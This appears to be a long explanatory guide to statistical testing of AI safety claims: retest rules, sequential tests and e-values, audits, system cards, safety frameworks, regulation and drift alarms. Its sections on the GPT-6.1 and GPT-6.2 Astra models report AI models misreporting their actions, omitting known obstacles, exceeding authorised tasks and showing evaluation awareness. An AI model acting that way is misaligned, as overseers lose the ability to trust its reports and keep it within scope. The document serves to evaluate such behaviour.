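These figures probably overstate the winner's curse, because the reference value is a weighted average over all the candidates, not the winner's true score. A candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so a winner that really is better will also score above the reference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gap includes such differences between reporting rules as well as error.

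### What a plan can require after a fail

A company can compare as many candidates as it likes on development prompts without raising the false-pass rate, provided that it sends only one to the locked test. If that candidate fails, testing again can raise the rate, so the plan can require a count of all attempts, fresh prompts and a tighter limit.

The count of attempts has to include abandoned and unpublished ones. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, with the same models' scores under a range of plausible prompts. Most published scores were above the median score across those prompts. The paper compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try several analyses and report the one that gives the result they want.

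Fresh prompts matter in a retest because a developer can fix the exact failures that the last test found. Suppose 1.5% of all possible prompts draw a harmful response, and a test of 1,000 prompts includes 15 that do. If the developer blocks those 15 and reruns the same test, it will find no failures, but the rate across all possible prompts will still be almost exactly 1.5%.

A company that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can make up for the extra chances to pass by halving the permitted error each time, from 2.5% on the first attempt to 1.25% on the second and so on. The total cannot exceed 5%, however many attempts follow. With 1,000 fresh prompts each time, the assistant could then pass with up to 3 harmful responses on each of the first two attempts, 2 on each of the next two and 1 on the fifth. An assistant with a true rate of 0.3% would pass the first attempt about 65% of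 the time, compared with 82% if the company had committed to a single attempt at the full 5%.

Users get whichever version of the assistant passes, so their risk covers the whole series of versions tested. The company may argue that a repaired assistant is a different system and should be tested at the full 5%. That would keep the 5% cap for each version taken alone, but it would not hold the risk across the series to 5%.

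Software can help enforce a single attempt. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of language models that vary how long they compute, sealed its test set behind a guard program. The program checked that the hashes of the protocol, code and model matched the locked versions, then created a marker file that it could not overwrite, and only then read the test data. When someone ran it again, it found the marker and stopped. This prevents accidental reruns, but a determined developer who has the files could copy them or delete the marker, so it is still safer if an outside party holds the prompts.

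### Looking before the end

Evaluators who look at the data five times, at equal intervals, and apply an ordinary 5% test each time have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The effect is smaller in the running example because no assistant can pass in the first 298 prompts. If the evaluators looked after every 200 prompts and declared a pass as soon as the exact upper limit was below 1%, an assistant at the boundary would pass 6.2% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a single look after 1,000 prompts. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value indefinitely will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis.

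Clinical trials deal with this through group-sequential designs, which fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five looks at an overall two-sided 5% level, Pocock's 1977 design uses a threshold of about 1.6% at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design starts at about 0.0005% and ends at about 4.2%. The O'Brien-Fleming design makes it very hard to stop early but loses little power at the final look, which is useful if the evaluators expect to run the whole test anyway.

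Both designs use the normal approximation, which works poorly when harm is rare. With counts this small, evaluators can calculate the error exactly. For example, they could pass the assistant after 500 prompts if none drew a harmful response, and otherwise continue to 1,000 prompts and pass it if at most 4 of all 1,000 did. The false-pass rate would be 3.2%, still under the cap, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% would pass at the first look 37% of the time.

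Stopping early without a pass needs no correction. Once the assistant has given its fifth harmful response, it cannot pass the 1,000-prompt test, so the evaluators can stop. They may want to continue if they need the full count to decide what to repair.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, Abraham Wald published a test that checks the evidence after every observation. It compares two specific rates, here an acceptable 0.2% and an unacceptable 1%. After n prompts with k harmful responses, the evaluators calculate how much more probable the results are at the lower rate:

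ratio = (0.002/0.01)ᵏ × (0.998/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each harmless response multiplies the ratio by about 1.008, and each harmful one divides it by 5. With target rates of 5% for false passes and 10% for false fails, the assistant passes when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05, which is 18. The test ends without a pass when the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.105.

A clean run reaches 18 after 360 prompts, since ln 18 / ln(0.998/0.99) is about 359.1. Each harmful response adds about 200 prompts:

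| Harmful responses so far | Ends without a pass if the last of them came by prompt | Passes at prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 360 |
| 1 | – | 561 |
| 2 | 122 | 762 |
| 3 | 323 | 963 |
| 4 | 524 | 1,164 |

For an assistant with a true rate of 0.2%, the test would end after about 530 prompts on average, and the assistant would pass about 94% of the time. The fixed test with 773 prompts has almost the same power. For an assistant at the 1% boundary, the test would end after about 310 prompts on average. Tests take longest when the true rate is near 0.5%, because the results don't clearly favor passing or failing. They average about 620 prompts, and a few take far longer, so the plan should set a maximum and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

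Wald's thresholds are approximate, so they guarantee only that the false-pass rate is at most 1/18, or 5.6%. Here it is about 5.2%. Evaluators who want a strict 5% limit have to require a ratio of 20.

### Evidence as a bet

That stricter rule can be read as a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the assistant is unsafe. Each harmless response multiplies the bettor's money by about 1.008 (0.998/0.99), and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate of harmful responses is exactly 1%, the expected factor is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the bettor loses money on average.

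By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair or losing game is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The evaluators can therefore pass the assistant as soon as the bettor has $20, or stop at any other time for any reason, without raising the false-pass rate above 5%. The bettor's money when the game stops is called an e-value, and the running record of that money is called an e-process.

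This freedom requires more prompts. A clean run takes 373 prompts to reach $20, compared with 299 in a fixed test. A bolder bettor who staked everything on the assistant never giving a harmful response would also reach $20 after 299 clean prompts. But a single harmful response would leave that bettor with nothing, however many clean ones followed. The more cautious bettor could recover with about 200 more prompts. The plan has to fix the bet, or a rule for choosing each bet from earlier results, before the next response arrives.

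A confidence sequence extends this to an interval. The evaluators run a separate bet against every possible harm rate and keep the rates whose bettors have not yet reached $20. With 95% probability, the true rate stays in the interval throughout the test. An ordinary 95% interval can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time when the results determine when to stop, as Hsu and Shekhar (2026) note in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

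E-processes also allow the hypothesis to change during a test. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses them to decide when a model has produced enough answers to settle on one. The leading answer may change from one response to the next, and Wald's guarantee was not designed for hypotheses that shift with the data. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee for certifying that a chosen answer is the model's most common one, though that answer may still be wrong. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies a threshold of the same form as 1/0.05 after deployment, to revoke a pass.

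### How much sequential evaluation saves

*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of answers that people or expensive judges have to label. A small language model predicts the result for every item in a pool. The method then favours items whose predictions are most likely to be wrong when choosing what to label, and corrects for this unequal sampling. It keeps updating a confidence sequence and stops when the interval is at most 5 percentage points wide.

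On three standard benchmarks, this took 54% to 62% fewer labels than a plain e-value method. On the one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the median number of labels fell from 6,889 to 3,156. A simpler version without the small model's guesses reduced the number of labels by 37% to 46%, so most of the reduction does not depend on them. In a simulated check, the intervals of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time when evaluators stopped at the target width, above the intended maximum of 5%. CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time.

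These savings don't carry over directly to rare harm. An interval 5 points wide usually cannot show that a rate is below 1%. CELEUS also widens its interval because the pool is only a sample of possible inputs. With a pool of 1,000 prompts, that allowance alone is about 4.7 points on each side, so the chat assistant could never pass.

Choosing test questions strategically can slow an evaluation down. Hsu and Shekhar used older models' records to predict which questions a new model would get right, and chose questions that should narrow the interval fastest. The interval stays valid even if the predictions are bad, but on some datasets random selection worked better. When some questions have a very small chance of selection, bets must be small to stay valid, so evidence builds up slowly.

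The choice of formula can matter more than the choice between a fixed and a sequential test. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a three-way rule to a model's rate of false statements on a single question. The model answers repeatedly until the rate passes or fails, or the sampling budget runs out, and returns an answer only after a pass. The paper's confidence sequence is valid at every stopping time, but it is no narrower when the observed rate is near zero than when the rate is higher. At the 95% level, it would need about 32,300 clean responses to put the upper limit below 1%, compared with 373 for the bet above.

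### Audits that choose where to look

Expert testers usually follow up whatever looks weak instead of drawing prompts at random, often with only 10 to 50 cases. Zhou and colleagues developed a test for this kind of audit. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the total (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold.

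The auditor places two bets. The first is against the claim that the system has no failure mode. If it reaches $20, the auditor has shown that there is one. The second is against the claim that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a set number of observations. If that bet reaches $20, the system passes the audit. Each bet can use the full 5%, because at most one of the two claims is true.

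Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot save time on the second bet. Before the auditor has made the set number of observations, no valid test can pass a system more than 5% of the time, even a system that deserves to pass, because the auditor might still find the failure mode. Evidence of a failure can come much sooner. In a simulation where the auditor already knew where the failure was, 15 to 25 observations were enough.

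They also tried the method on software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, against a threshold of 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found the failure more often than auditors using a fixed sampling scheme. A small sample can be enough to detect failures this large, but twenty prompts would reveal a dangerous topic in the chat assistant only if harmful responses to it were common.

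In the simulations, auditors with a fixed scheme often passed systems that had a failure mode. The mathematics was correct, since the systems did pass those particular audits, but a reader could easily take a pass as evidence of safety. As with other attack campaigns, a plan that uses this method needs a positive control, and the results don't estimate the assistant's overall harm rate.

### Deciding when enough surprises have appeared

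A developer can also stop testing when new kinds of failure have become rare. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can check this limit after every session and stop when it falls below a chosen tolerance.

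The method bets that the probability of a new kind of failure is already below the tolerance. This bet does badly early in testing, when almost every failure is new. The method therefore splits its stake among many bets that start at different times, so that some avoid the early losses. This works because each new kind of failure is known once it has been seen, so the probability of finding another can only fall, unless a repair during testing introduces new failures.

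Li and colleagues prove that the limit holds with the chosen confidence at every stopping time. They also prove that once the true probability is clearly below the tolerance, the extra wait grows only with the logarithm of the time the probability took to fall that far. If the probability is just below the tolerance, the wait can be arbitrarily long, and no other valid method can avoid this.

They tested the method on recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. With a tolerance of 10%, it stopped after 3,045 sessions on average when every session had a correct label. Combining a cheap automatic judge with spot checks needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. This is worthwhile if labels are expensive and sessions are cheap.

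A 10% tolerance is far looser than the 1% boundary in the running example, and the two measure different things. An assistant that kept giving the same dangerous answer would quickly satisfy Li and colleagues' rule, because a repeated failure is not a surprise. A team can use the rule to judge when exploratory testing has stopped turning up much that is new, but the assistant still has to pass the planned test of its harm rate.

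## Checking a published verdict against its plan

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (or model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A card may report that the model met the company's standard without saying how hard that standard was to meet. Readers can check such a claim in six steps:

1. Find the boundary and the date on which the company fixed it. If the boundary first appears next to the results, the company may have chosen it to fit them.
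2. Find the number of harmful results and the number of trials, and make sure that both count the same thing.
3. Calculate the confidence limit and compare it with the boundary.
4. Work out the power. This matters most when a report says only that the evaluators found no significant problem, because a small test rarely finds one.
5. Look for deviations from the plan, such as a new scoring rule, dropped prompts or an earlier attempt that failed.
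6. Find out what the company had said it would do after a fail. If it would have released the model anyway, the pass made no difference.

If the boundary or the count is missing, readers cannot reproduce the verdict and have to rely on the company's judgement.

### Four prompts out of 328

Public disclosures rarely report usable counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one endpoint with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. It appears in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. On four of 328 held-out prompts, Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. None of the nine disclosures reported how similar related responses were.

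The result is inconclusive under the running example's 1% boundary, which Anthropic did not set, because the observed rate is 1.2%, with one-sided 95% limits of about 0.4% and 2.8%. The test was also small for this purpose. With 328 prompts, a model can pass only if it gives no harmful responses, and a model with a true rate of 0.3% would do that 37% of the time.

The unit of analysis causes more trouble, because Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four harmful cases are prompts. A reader who divided 4 by 1,640 would get a rate of 0.24% and an upper limit of about 0.56%, which would look like an easy pass. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20, and 20 would put the observed rate at 1.2%. The low end is unlikely because, according to the card, about half of the model's responses to one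 of the four prompts were harmful. Kaur notes that nobody can recover the rate per response from the card.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that would settle such questions. For each kind of harm, developers would report the trial unit, both exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between those responses, and the upper limit. They would also report the smallest difference the test could reliably detect and how often the same attack succeeded on a positive control. Kaur says developers already have the data for all of this when they run a test, so they would mostly just need to report it.

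When responses are grouped, Kaur advises against dividing the counts by the design effect and then applying the exact method, because that method assumes a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model accounts for the grouping directly by letting the harm rate vary from prompt to prompt.

Even a correct limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a chat service. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most people use a chat service for ordinary purposes, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

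### What reporting standards leave out

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists what readers would need in order to check common kinds of claim. One example is the claim that a training method made a model refuse 99% of jailbreak variants, which are prompts reworded to get past its safeguards. To check this, a reader needs the jailbreaks, the principles used in training, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the jailbreaks and omit the scoring rules.

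The 99% is hard to interpret without the number of variants. One failure in 100 variants puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 4.7%, while 100 failures in 10,000 put it at 1.2%. Developers have a good reason to withhold working jailbreaks, but the counts would be of little use to an attacker.

Under STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should describe how they built a test, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how people did on the same tasks, and how the results support their conclusion. Reports are often weakest on the last item. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that models often score well on companies' evaluations, and that companies usually don't explain why these results show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

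Better records alone would not fix this. Reuel and colleagues deliberately designed their Evaluation Cards without a judgment of whether a score is good enough for a safety or regulatory threshold, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. A company could fill in every field on a card and still not tell readers which score would have stopped the release.

### Thresholds in words and in numbers

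Developers set their thresholds for the most severe harms in safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that call for stronger protection. Most of these thresholds are descriptions that somebody has to interpret. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, but it gives no number for "significantly".

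The same policy has a numerical threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the rate of AI progress doubles from its normal level and automation is plausibly a major reason. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year.

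This number still depends heavily on judgement, because Anthropic has to estimate the normal rate. If the measured growth was 60-fold and the normal rate is ninefold, progress was 1.86 times normal, which is below the threshold. With a normal rate of 7.5-fold, the same growth is 2.03 times normal and above the threshold. A plan would have to fix the baseline, and specify how to treat its uncertainty, before anyone measured the growth.

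OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could create unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Critical level for self-improvement has a numerical test, under which a generation of progress takes one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. The cybersecurity level is defined only in words. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model meets it because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Because "many" has no number attached, a reader cannot tell how many systems would be enough to meet the level.

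The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes its Critical Capability Levels mainly in words. DeepMind adds early-warning tests with thresholds meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches a level. The company's own governance bodies decide how to respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make the decisions themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that determinations "may be" reviewed with this group and overseen by a board committee. Anthropic's research threshold is met "if we determine" that it is. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the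 company's investors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. These reviews let outsiders assess the company's reasoning after it is written, but don't give them a say in setting the pass-fail boundary beforehand.

In its first announcement about Astra, in August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on results from the preceding few days and "expert assessments" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Like the running example, this presumes the model dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. Readers can see that presumption in the announcement, but they could check the verdict against a plan only if OpenAI had said in advance which results would rule the capability out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 framework for saying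 almost nothing about the evaluations, and argues that its lack of detail on the level of assurance makes it a weak commitment.

### Boundaries that move

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, contained something close to a decision rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, once it had put a specified set of stronger safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. "Far enough" was a matter of judgement, but the policy at least tied that judgement to a decision about deployment.

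In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new policy adds regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that flexibility is the new policy's basic design principle and that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

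Anthropic's argument about competitors may be right, but it concerns the sixth step, the action after a fail, and doesn't justify a vague boundary. A company can state exactly which result would count as a fail and separately admit that it might still release the model if competitors had already released something similar. Readers would then know when the company had released a model that failed.

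Readers also need to know which version of a framework was in force before the test. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and compared the changes with the developers' accounts of each revision. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes (95% interval 59% to 69%), a reader of the developer's account would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the kind of commitment. Under the stricter standard, the share was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings.

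The interval understates the uncertainty in the shares. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, reviewed about a third of the rows individually. No other person coded the data independently. Repeated runs of the AI system agreed closely, but they could all share the same errors. Separately, a weaker commitment may be a sensible correction.

A marked-up comparison of the two texts avoids much of the problem. Anthropic has published one for every revision since version 2.2. The comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 shows all five material changes among 61 commitments. By the strict standard, two of those changes could not have been identified from the change log and version history alone. Across the collection, developers replaced nine files without a new version label. Anyone who plans to check a verdict later should therefore save a copy of the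 framework and its hash before the test.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. The rewrite may be justified, since most of the text dates from 2023, before anyone had seen such a model. But a company that revises a threshold when its models are already at or near it knows roughly which side of the new one they will fall on.

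### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users.

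OpenAI does not appear to have published a numerical boundary for either behaviour. The capability thresholds in its framework cover only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name.

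The meaning of "worse on two" depends on how many evaluations OpenAI ran and how large the declines were. If it ran 20 independent evaluations and tested each for a decline at the 5% level, a model that was no worse on any of them would still show at least two significant declines 26% of the time. OpenAI may have had much stronger evidence than two declines at the 5% level.

The missing boundary matters more for the next model that passes than for a decision to hold a model back, because even an unplanned finding can justify blocking a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

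### The GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess the biological, cyber and self-improvement thresholds from "additional informational assessments". This separation resembles the one between primary and secondary endpoints, and helps readers see which results were supposed to count.

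thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes conclusions from the card that are harder to check. OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement. These determinations mean the models are capable enough to need stronger safeguards. The equivalent of a pass in the running example is OpenAI's further judgement that its safeguards are sufficient for release.

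The card also says that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is an equivalence claim, so it needs a margin. Suppose the old model misreported its work on 25 of 500 tasks and the new one on 35 of a separate 500. The difference of 2 percentage points is not statistically significant, so a company could describe the models as similar. But the one-sided upper confidence limit on the difference is about 4.5 points, so the new model's rate could be almost double the old one's.

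OpenAI reports one exception. The two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. This is close to the behaviour for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A rule that a new model must be no worse than its predecessor at honest reporting might have stopped both releases. OpenAI may have found the decline in GPT-6.2 smaller, or thought that other safeguards made up for it. Without a published boundary, nobody outside the company can tell whether it applied the same standard in September and November.

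To repair a decline in jailbreak resistance, OpenAI adjusted what both models refuse when users make high-risk requests, but thezvi describes the decline as only partly mitigated. A reader applying the rules for repeated attempts would want to know whether OpenAI tested the adjusted models on fresh prompts and how many adjustments it tried.

Finally, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes similar scores for the two less reassuring.

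OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that count against its own models, and readers can use those results to ask specific questions. But these statements don't include the pass-fail boundary readers would need for the first step of the check.

### What regulators require

European law will require some developers to fix a pass-fail boundary in advance. Under Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act, providers must test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

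The article doesn't specify a confidence level, a sample size, or whether the observed rate or a confidence limit must fall below the threshold. Two providers could both set a threshold of 1%, and one could pass a system with nine harmful responses in 1,000 while the other failed a system with five. The Act requires the technical documentation to include dated and signed test reports. Regulators who ask for these reports can compare their dates with the date the threshold was set, but the public generally cannot.

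A general chat assistant is not usually a high-risk system under the Act. The most capable general-purpose models fall under other parts of the Act, and their developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code calls for measurable tiers of risk. It also calls for evaluations with internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to measure), external validity (the results apply outside the test) and reproducibility. A statistical analysis plan is one way to meet these requirements, but developers must choose the numbers themselves.

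US guidance is voluntary. In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations and a separate report on statistical models for evaluations. The report on statistical models distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval around the assistant's harm rate is much narrower if the company's claim covers only the 1,000 prompts tested than if it covers all such prompts, as it does in the running example.

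Zhu explains that developers who have signed the EU Code must send each framework update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework within thirty days, with a justification. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong document, because it gives the reasons for a change but may not list what changed. Requiring developers to list every change would add little work and would help readers most with the first step.

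### Can fixed numbers keep up?

Developers reasonably object to fixed boundaries. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too fast for the company to give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's experience supports this, since a few days of new results changed its view of Astra's cyber capabilities. A boundary set on a hard test in January may be useless by June because the test has become trivial.

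This is a good argument against fixing a number in a framework for years, but a weaker one against fixing a number in the plan for one release, which has to last only from the start of the test to the verdict. Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. A company that can revise its policy that often can also set a boundary before each test.

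A company can fix its passing rule in advance and still respond to surprises, because it can hold back a model over an unplanned finding even if the model passes. It needs to change the rule only if it wants to release a model that would have failed under the original one, and then it can publish the change and explain it.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. The thresholds would change as safety techniques improved, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards would take some judgement. Perplexity measures general capability, not harm, so it could not replace a boundary on a harm rate. But the proposal shows that a leading developer considers numerical thresholds compatible with rapid progress.

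The objection is strongest for dangers that nobody can measure directly. Evaluators will not count successful biological attacks, and a precise boundary on a biology quiz may only give false confidence if the quiz predicts little about real laboratory work. A developer can still say which evidence would change its mind. For example, the biology trial by Hong and colleagues ruled out a fivefold increase in novices' success but not a doubling, so whether the result is reassuring depends on how large an increase the plan treats as dangerous. If a company reports only that it found "no significant uplift", readers cannot tell whether it would treat a doubling as dangerous or only a fivefold increase.

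## Setting a drift alarm

A pass describes the assistant as it was during the test, with the kinds of requests people sent at the time. Drift is any later change in the system, its inputs or its error rate. A drift alarm is a rule, fixed in the plan, that signals when monitoring data no longer match the conditions under which the assistant passed.

Suppose that after the release, the company audits 500 conversations every week, and reviewers label one response in each as harmful or clean. The company has to pick the conversations at random rather than from user complaints. Conversations that users complain about contain more harm than the rest, and complaints can double just because somebody moved the complaint button to a more visible place.

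### What can change after a pass

| What changes | Example | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Role-play rises from 5% to 25% of requests | Counts of each type of request |
| The relation between inputs and harm | Regulators withdraw a medicine that the assistant recommends | Labels from reviewers who know about the withdrawal |
| The judge | The provider updates the model that labels responses | A fixed set of responses that the judge labels again every week |
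| The model as served | The provider compresses the model or edits its hidden instructions | Fixed test prompts, sent again and again |

A change in the judge is easy to mistake for a change in the assistant. If the judge's specificity falls from 99.8% to 99%, it wrongly flags another 0.8% of clean responses, and the apparent harm rate rises by almost as much as if the true rate had risen from 0.2% to 1%. The weekly check on a fixed set of responses distinguishes the two, because any change in how those responses are labeled comes from the judge.

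The model users get can change even when nobody retrains it. In three incidents in 2025, Grok, xAI's assistant, ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Quick alarms and late labels

An alarm on the inputs is quick because a program can sort requests by type within minutes. In the earlier example, the assistant gave harmful responses to 0.2% of direct requests and 4% of role-play requests. When role-play rises from 5% to 25% of requests, the number of role-play requests in a week's audit rises from about 25 to about 125, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. Harmful responses rise only from about two to about six, and six in one week could still be due to chance.

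But the same alarm would sound in exam season, when students send three times as many chemistry questions and the assistant answers them all safely. It would also stay silent after the medicine was withdrawn, since people would keep asking the same questions. An alarm on the harm rate avoids both mistakes but requires waiting for labels. Reviewers may need days to read a batch, and some harms are discovered only when a user reports what happened next.

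A company can use both alarms if the plan gives them different consequences. An input alarm might only require reviewers to label more conversations of the type that has become more common, while an alarm on the harm rate ends the pass.

### Three control charts

Factories have monitored defect rates since the 1920s with control charts, which the physicist Walter Shewhart introduced. On a Shewhart chart, evaluators plot each week's harm rate and sound the alarm when it is more than three standard errors from the expected rate. If the expected rate is 0.2%, the standard error for 500 responses is also about 0.2%, so the upper limit is about 0.8%, and four or more harmful responses in a week set off the alarm. If the assistant hasn't changed, this happens about once in 53 weeks. If the harm rate rises to 1%, the first full week has a 74% chance of setting off the alarm.

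A Shewhart chart compares each week's count with the limit separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. Three harmful responses every week would be three times the expected number but would never cross the limit.

An exponentially weighted average carries information over from earlier weeks. With a weight of 0.2, the calculation is

new average = 0.2 × this week's rate + 0.8 × old average

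Averaging reduces the noise, and with this weight the standard error of the average settles at a third of the weekly rate's. The three-standard-error limit is then about 0.4%. Three harmful responses a week, a rate of 0.6%, would raise the average from 0.2% to 0.28%, 0.34%, 0.395% and 0.44% over four weeks, and the alarm would sound in the fourth. A smaller weight makes the chart better at catching slow drift and worse at catching a sudden jump.

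The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It is designed to detect a change of a stated size that may begin at any moment. It compares two rates as Wald's sequential test does, but with the direction reversed, so that evidence of harm raises the total.

### A cumulative sum for the assistant

Suppose the evaluators want to know when the harm rate rises from 0.2% to 1%. A harmful response is five times as probable at the higher rate, and ln 5 is 1.609. A clean response is slightly less probable, and ln(0.99/0.998) is −0.00805. After every audited response they update the sum:

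- harmful: add 1.609
- clean: subtract 0.00805, but never go below zero

The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold fixed in the plan. One harmful response raises the sum as much as 200 harmless ones lower it.

The floor at zero stops good results from building up a negative sum that would delay the alarm. Without it, a year of clean performance at 0.2% would take the sum to about −125. If the rate then rose to 1%, the sum would need about 31 weeks just to return to zero.

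The height determines the run length, the number of responses until an alarm. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The figures below treat responses as independent and start with the sum at zero:

| True harm rate | Alarm at height 3 | Alarm at height 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (no change) | 5,750 responses, or 11.5 weeks | 51,400 responses, or 103 weeks |
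| 1% | 319 responses, or 0.6 weeks | 568 responses, or 1.1 weeks |

Two harmful responses are enough to go from zero to height 3 if no more than 27 clean ones come between them. Reaching height 5 from zero takes at least four harmful responses, with no more than 178 clean ones among them. Height 5 is the better choice here because raising the height from 3 to 5 makes false alarms one-ninth as frequent and delays a true alarm by only about half a week. Height 5 also gives about half as many false alarms as the Shewhart chart and responds slightly faster to a rise to 1%.

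The time between false alarms varies widely, so even with an average of 103 weeks, there is about a 40% chance of one in the first year.

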